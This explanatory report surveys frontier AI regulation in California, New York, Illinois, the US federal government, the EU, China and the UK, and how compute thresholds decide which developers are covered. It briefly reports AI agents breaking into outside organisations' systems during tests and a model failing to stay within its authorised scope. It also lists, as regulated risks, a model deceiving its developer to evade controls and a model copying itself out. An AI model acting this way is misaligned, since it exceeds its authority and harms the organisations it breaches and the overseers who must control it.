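# Limits on AI development: who sets them and how they are enforced when some people do not comply

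## Why limits on AI development do not bind everyone

Limits on AI development are rules about how people may build, test and release powerful artificial intelligence. Governments write some of them into law, companies adopt others for themselves, and a few proposals would have international bodies set more. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and each limit applies to only some of the people who build AI. For example, a Californian law of September 2025, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the handful of companies that train the largest models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the richest must also publish a safety framework, which says what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them.

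The Californian law does not cover Prime Intellect or DeepSeek, two companies that build AI models. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of 22 at Prime Intellect took a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published, trained it further for two months and released the result. In the team's own tests, it beat Z.ai's finished version on all six benchmarks, by about one point in graduate-level science and eight in general knowledge. Prime Intellect did far too little training of its own to count under the law. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trains its own models from the beginning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the largest of these roughly three to six months behind the world's best models at reasoning, and DeepSeek published it for anyone to download. Californian officials cannot inspect or stop DeepSeek's work, and by the company's published figures, its main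 training run also used only about a tenth of the computation at which the law begins to apply.

Lawmakers set such limits because they fear that people could misuse the most capable models or lose control of them. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed similar dangers in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have such dangerous abilities. Three years later, the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expected Congress to ask the American cybersecurity agency how it was countering a surge of AI-enabled attacks. This forecast does not measure the attacks, but it shows how much less hypothetical the concern has become. The likelihood and timing of the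 gravest harms remain uncertain, as Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of American rules.

Limits also have drawbacks. California's legislature credits AI with advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and a rule that slows development delays these too. Limits can also reduce competition, because compliance burdens small firms most and rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this legal risk. Independent researchers could lose out as well. The Prime Intellect team published its methods expressly to narrow the gap between what large companies and small laboratories can build.

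### How a model is made, and where a rule can take hold

A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on how it made its Llama 3 models, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and gains most of its knowledge in the process. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and write better code. The developer then releases the model, and people begin to use it.

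Pre-training takes by far the most computation of any stage in developing a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's series. Meta ran up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips on it at once, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second. At that pace the run takes about 67 days, or 26 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs two dollars (an assumption, for scale only), the run costs about $53 million before salaries, data and failed attempts. The chips alone draw some 11 megawatts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rules tied to computation burden hardly anyone, because only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. Pre-training is also the easiest stage for a regulator to control, since it needs thousands of scarce chips in one place for months.

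Later training has no such natural floor. Most of it consists of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model at a small fraction of the original cost, and the range of effort is enormous:

- At the low end, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports fine-tuning a published model of 3 billion parameters in under ten minutes on part of a single H100. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program rewards good answers, took between 20 hours and three days on the same hardware.
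- *X-Intelligence 3.0* (2025) describes a specialist model for the display industry. Its makers started from published models of 32 billion parameters and used 16 chips of an older type, Nvidia's A100.
- Prime Intellect had 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips for two months. At the same assumed two dollars an hour that comes to about $1.5 million, a sum within reach of a start-up or a well-funded university group.

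Fine-tuning often uses distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. INTELLECT-3 learned to reason from text that came largely from R1, an earlier DeepSeek model. The technique is common, and developers often use it on their own models. DeepSeek, for example, first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into one. Meta also added Llama 3's safety measures during later training, so whoever does this stage has a large influence on what the finished model will refuse to do.

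When a developer releases a model, it can keep the weights (the trained parameters) on its own servers and let customers send questions, or it can publish them so that anyone can run and alter the model. A model with published weights is called open-weight. A company that keeps the weights can later block a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. A rule addressed to the original developer can therefore do little after an open-weight model is released.

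Using an AI model takes far less than developing one. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) documents the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, with 284 billion parameters, running on a single server with AMD accelerators. Getting it to run correctly and fast took skilled engineering, but it did not require a data centre like a frontier company's.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to act during development, at deployment and afterwards. The rules that followed focus mainly on development. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the regimes based on amounts of computation and found that all of them attach duties to the computation used to train a model, and none to the computation used to run it. That choice is understandable, since far fewer people can pre-train a frontier model than can run one. But most of what happens to a model after publication therefore falls outside the part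 of the system that regulators see best.

### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation, and it measures an amount of work, whereas a chip's speed is a number of operations per second. Nobody has to count the operations one by one. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the standard approximation:

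C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards costs about four more. (Running a finished model needs only the first two, one reason why use is so cheap.) For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the sum is

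6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the figure Meta reports.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, so its pre-training comes to just under 10^25 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion in the formula would give a figure more than thirty times too high. The table applies the formula to models of very different sizes, including Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

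| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, pre-training | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pre-training | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| INTELLECT-3, first round of fine-tuning | 12 billion | 217 billion | 1.6 × 10^22 |

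The last row understates Prime Intellect's computation because it leaves out the later work, a second round of fine-tuning and a long period of reinforcement learning. The formula estimates reinforcement learning poorly because a model has to generate practice answers before it can learn from them, and the team used 44 of its 60 servers for generating and only 16 for learning. An upper limit is easier to calculate. If all 512 chips had run at the speed of Meta's for the full two months, they would have performed about 10^24 operations, less than a thirtieth of the number in the Llama run.

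A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26, so Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but below California's. Pre-training alone brought DeepSeek-V4-Pro to within about three per cent of the EU threshold, and its later training may well have put it over.

### Three groups outside the rules

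Some people are covered by a limit and break it. Others lawfully stay below its threshold or outside its scope, and others work beyond the reach of whoever set it. Which group someone falls into depends on the rule, since a developer may have duties under EU law but none under California law for the same model.

A developer covered by a rule might understate its training compute, skip a required test or keep quiet about an incident. The regulator knows who the developer is, and the company has revenue, offices and customers to lose. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such companies, according to its *General FAQ*. Detecting a breach is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the European, American and British arrangements and found that all of them relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to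 check those figures or confirm that a company had disclosed every training run.

Prime Intellect, by contrast, has no need to hide its work from California, because the state's legislators deliberately left small developers out of the law. They wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded in the same findings that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. European rules are similarly lenient with people who alter existing models. The Commission interprets them to mean that someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the new training uses more than a third of the original compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state before it legislated, describes thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can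 measure. Better enforcement cannot close a gap written into the law. Legislators would have to lower the compute threshold, and each reduction would cover more people with less money for lawyers, eventually including a researcher using part of one chip.

Being based in another country does not by itself exempt a developer. A foreign company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has to follow European rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that if the company expressly excludes European use and another firm builds the model into a product there anyway, that firm becomes the responsible provider. But a government cannot enter a data centre abroad and halt a training run. It can try to restrict the chips that the foreign developer buys, put pressure on companies at home that host the foreign model (WilmerHale expects closer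 scrutiny of American hosts of Chinese open-weight models), or negotiate with the other government.

No single remedy works on all three groups. A fine can work on a covered developer that breaks a rule and is within the regulator's reach, but not on a team that broke no rule. A lower threshold would cover that team, but it would not expose a large company that misreports its figures or stop a training run in China. Restrictions on chip exports may slow the foreign developer, but they would not affect a domestic team that rents a few hundred chips for two months. Developers in one group can also build on work from another. INTELLECT-3 started from weights that Z.ai had published and was trained partly on text generated by a DeepSeek model, so its main inputs would have been freely available even if every developer California covers had complied fully.

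## Who sets the limits

Frontier developers wrote limits for themselves before most governments wrote any. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a later paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine texts: the Seoul commitments, the European code of practice, a proposal by the AI company Anthropic and six American state bills. It found that all nine give developers the same four duties: to write a framework, assess their models' dangers, take steps to reduce them and publish the framework, sometimes with parts removed. The most demanding state bills failed, and those that became law stayed close to what companies were already doing. Most rule-makers therefore want similar things from developers. They differ more in whether they can enforce a developer's framework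 and in who decides what it must contain.

### Developers

A developer has more direct control over its models than any government does. It can halt a training run, keep a finished model in-house or switch it off for every customer without going to court. It also decides which dangers would justify these steps, and it can revise that decision later.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been in earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but was removed in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. A serious argument for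 the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a pledge to pause only with a significant lead would not bind any company in a close race.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated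 Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after further incidents, and promised to resume only once it was confident in new safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

So developers do sometimes pause without an order from anyone. But these pauses came after something had gone wrong, each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and no pause applied to a competitor. If the companies agreed to slow down together, they would run the antitrust risk described earlier. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary of the autumn's events.

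### The American states

California's September 2025 law, SB 53, legally binds a company to its own framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out the duties for laboratory staff. The strictest duties apply only to developers that are above the compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as critical:

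- a death or injury that results from loss of control of a model;
- a catastrophic risk that comes to pass;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer in order to get around the developer's controls (unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it).

The largest companies must also follow the framework they publish. Every three months they send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. This duty matters because several of the incidents of summer 2026 happened in tests and training runs, before any customer was involved. Employees who assess or manage risk may report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, and the law forbids their employer from punishing them for it.

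Under SB 53, developers set their own safety standards. The law lists the topics a framework must address, including risk assessment, the security of the weights and work with outside parties, but it does not say how safe a model must be. A company faces a fine if it breaks its own framework, but it can comply by writing an undemanding one and following it. A large developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a rewrite like Anthropic's would be lawful in California. Still, the law makes once-voluntary promises enforceable while they stand, and companies cannot drop them without disclosing the change.

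New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to the Californian law. Both laws let developers set the standard, but New York's requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Legislators in New York and California had tried something similar. New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, before the governor signed the bill. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final version, so a Californian developer need only disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. The Illinois law otherwise has much the same structure as the other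 two, so the auditor checks the company against a framework the company wrote. Even so, an audit could expose a large gap between what a developer has published and what it does, which a regulator who only reads reports would probably miss. The value of an audit depends on the auditor, and Crowell & Moring note that in October 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

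California considered much stronger powers in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The laws address catastrophes, for which the American bills set a threshold of around 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and leave smaller-scale misuse to other laws.

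### The federal government

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models. The administration had instead relied on voluntary arrangements and, for 18 days in June, on export controls.

President Trump's administration had opposed most AI regulation until April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then briefly considered a compulsory review before release, but the executive order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the National Security Agency will run classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Alston & Bird note that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Separately, five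 companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have pre-release testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a much less voluntary limit in a letter to Anthropic. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including users in the United States.

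The letter was of a kind that export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. With it, the Commerce Department privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, and both Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* report that it rested on two legal grounds:

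- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

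Neither ground fits well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. A more basic problem is that a person who types a question and reads the answer may not have received an export at all. Mayer Brown cite three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. They also mention a bill in Congress that would give the department the power to regulate such use, which suggests that the department lacks that power now. The government could answer that access ultimately amounts to a transfer of the technology, because a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this. Someone can also reconstruct a program's source code, with effort, from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat releasing that version to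 a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Anthropic had seen evidence of only one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which had turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling every model for similar reasons would halt nearly all new releases. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the departments that normally review export licences had not needed to approve the letter. Two Democratic and two Republican House members had already written to the department to ask for its evidence, criteria and legal authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

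The restriction ended before those questions were answered. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. In its letter, the department noted that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols for releasing these models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. At the White House's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, although it objected to making this a regular practice. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Developers therefore have good reason to treat the review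 as close to compulsory, even though its legal backing is doubtful. The power is also limited in kind, since the letter imposing the controls restricted access to two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training another.

In September the administration returned to persuasion. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments. Each company is to have four layers of control:

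1. controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and for biological and chemical dangers;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish standards together, so the companies would again write the rules they follow. The text says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Nothing released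 at its launch gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The Accord goes further than SB 53 by including an outside auditor, but a company that never appoints one faces no penalty under the Accord.

### The dispute over federal preemption

Preemption means federal law overrides state law. The administration has wanted it for most of Trump's second term, but Congress has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

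In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes two main instruments. A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department withholds some federal broadband money from states whose laws conflict with national policy. The order cannot repeal state laws, but federal pressure can still influence what states pass or keep. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on frontier models. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a milder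 one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original and before any court had ruled.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would cover developers above 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as California's. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are most of what SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 cover. An earlier draft by the two members would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate proposal from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner is also pending.

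The technology industry argues that a single national law would lower costs and make the rules consistent. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said that states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting requirements. He warned that the burden falls hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from the strictest states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

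Opponents reply that the states acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, said at the same debate that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He added that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so even a temporary freeze could leave states unable to respond to a new danger. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against such a freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to strike down state measures. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that only Congress, not the president or a federal agency, can cancel state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). He accepts that a single federal standard could be useful if it matches the strongest state protections.

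The industry's argument is stronger for AI in general than for frontier models. Most of those 1,134 bills had nothing to do with training the largest models, and the laws that do cover it are similar. A company that can report an incident to New York in 72 hours can easily report it to California in 15 days. The frontier laws mostly exempt small businesses. Illinois' audits add a real cost, but only for a few very large companies. However, the dangers these laws address cross state borders, which is a good reason for Congress to deal with them. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But a weak federal law that fully preempted state laws would remove the only binding American rules on frontier safety and put little in their place.

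The November elections shifted the balance towards the states. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor" preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A floor would meet Butler's main demand but give the industry much less uniformity than it wants, and someone would have to judge which state laws are more protective. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Trump can veto any that pass.

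### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The European Union has the broadest binding rules on frontier models. Under its AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have additional safety duties unless the European Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. The Act describes these duties only briefly, so a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved, provides the detail. Companies may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements and can expect more requests for information.

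Companies that sign the code's safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, accept much more specific duties than California imposes. They must assess four dangers: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Outside experts must evaluate each new model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days before release, and access to versions of the model with few safeguards, if they exist.

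Europe therefore leaves fewer decisions to the developer, but it still leaves some. For example, each company sets its own security goal, stating which attackers it intends to keep out. The code requires the goal to cover at least outside attackers other than states, and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before anyone places them on the market. Once a company plans to sell a model in Europe, it has duties well before the release date, but a model that it trains elsewhere and keeps for its own use may never fall under the Act.

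China also regulates AI mainly when it reaches the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures also govern content and training data, and they require services to uphold "core socialist values". The government sets these standards, and companies cannot choose milder ones. But the measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and they set no limit on the size of a training run. Under these measures, DeepSeek can train a model without the regulator's consent but must satisfy the regulator before it opens a chatbot to Chinese users.

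The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. The institute was one of the bodies that spent weeks probing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator.

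| Rule-maker | Binding or voluntary | Stage regulated | Who writes the safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Voluntary, unless a law makes the framework binding | Any stage the developer chooses | The developer |
| California (SB 53) | Binding | Development, internal use and release | The developer, on topics the state lists |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Binding from January 2027 | Development and release | The developer, in more detail |
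| Illinois (SB 315) | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Development and release | The developer, with an independent auditor checking |
| US government, order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Shortly before release | Federal agencies |
| US Commerce Department, letter of 12 June 2026 | Binding until 30 June 2026 | Access to finished models | The department, case by case |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Training and use | The signatory companies |
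| European Union (AI Act and code) | Act binding, code optional | Models for the European market, from development onwards | Independent experts and the Commission, with some goals left to the developer |
| China (interim measures) | Binding | Services offered to the public | The government |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Testing, mostly before release | No legal standard |

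## How a rule decides which developers it covers

California, New York and the European Union all wanted a test that a company could apply to itself before it started training a model, and all three chose the amount of computation used in training. This test is simple to state, but the computation needed for a given ability falls every year, and the test does not count everything that makes a model capable.

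### Why legislators chose training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using compute to decide which developers a rule covers. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can calculate training compute from a model's planned size and data before the model exists and its abilities can be tested. Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) similarly notes that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate the computation beforehand. Companies must therefore notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way.

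Developers cannot easily reduce the amount of computation they use, because with the same methods a smaller training run produces a weaker model. A company that rents out chips could check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

Cost also limits which developers a compute threshold covers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. Those estimates imply chips running almost twice as fast as Meta's did for Llama 3.1. At Meta's speed and two dollars a chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs closer to $14 million, and the European Commission has estimated tens of millions of euros. At any of these costs, students, most university groups and small firms fall below the threshold and don't need a separate exemption.

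But compute is only a stand-in for danger. More training usually reduces a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors usually mean more abilities, and more abilities can mean more risk, but none of these relationships is precise. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy". Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, defended that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

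### The thresholds on one scale

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California at 10^26, while proposals for international treaties range from 10^24 to 10^27. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run would cost $700,000 at the bottom of that range and $700 million at the top. A treaty with the lowest threshold would therefore bind a well-funded university group, while one with the highest would bind only a few companies.

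On 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53, DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That estimate is almost four times the threshold in the strictest treaty proposal, less than half the European threshold, and about one twenty-sixth of the Californian one.

V3.2-Exp was nevertheless much more capable than some models that the European threshold covers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared models' training compute with their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. V3.2-Exp scored 65.9. Fourteen months earlier, Llama 3.1 405B had scored below 30 with ten times the training compute.

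### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Suppose a developer needs C₀ FLOP to reach some ability today, and better methods and data divide that requirement by g every year. After t years the developer needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The requirement has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, which happens after

t = log 10 / log g

years. If g is 3, this takes 2.1 years. Since the European and Californian thresholds are exactly a factor of ten apart, t is also the time it takes for an ability that needed a run at California's threshold to need only one at Europe's. Estimates of g differ enormously.

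| Estimate | Yearly factor g | Stated range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3 | about 2 to 5 | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI newsletter, author's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| MIRI, median of ability levels | 16 | none given | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average of ability levels | 60 | none given | 7 months |

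*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest figure. It used more than 200 evaluations on two standard collections of text and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. It did not measure later training, which has since become much more important.

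Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability. To separate better methods from bigger runs, they had to know how much ability extra compute buys on its own, and they had enough data to measure this in only three families of Llama models. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Better methods added 0.297 units a year at fixed compute, so

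g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the smaller number. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. If g is 1, the bottom of the full range, a threshold would not decay.

MIRI's analysis estimates how little compute later developers need to match a score once one developer has reached it, which is the question that matters most for a threshold. The estimate includes gains from later training and distillation. But the method fits a separate line to a handful of models at each score, and the individual results range from a factor of 2 to 30,000 a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable for that reason and warned that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. The critic still predicted that by September 2026 someone would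 match V3.2-Exp's score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirteenth of what DeepSeek used. The post's author expected a reduction by a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that published estimates of the yearly factor for pre-training range from 1.1 to 300. The factor probably isn't constant, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains to a few rare changes, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also found larger gains in larger runs, so a small developer may benefit less than the averages suggest. However, its experiments used very small models, and its results for large ones are extrapolations.

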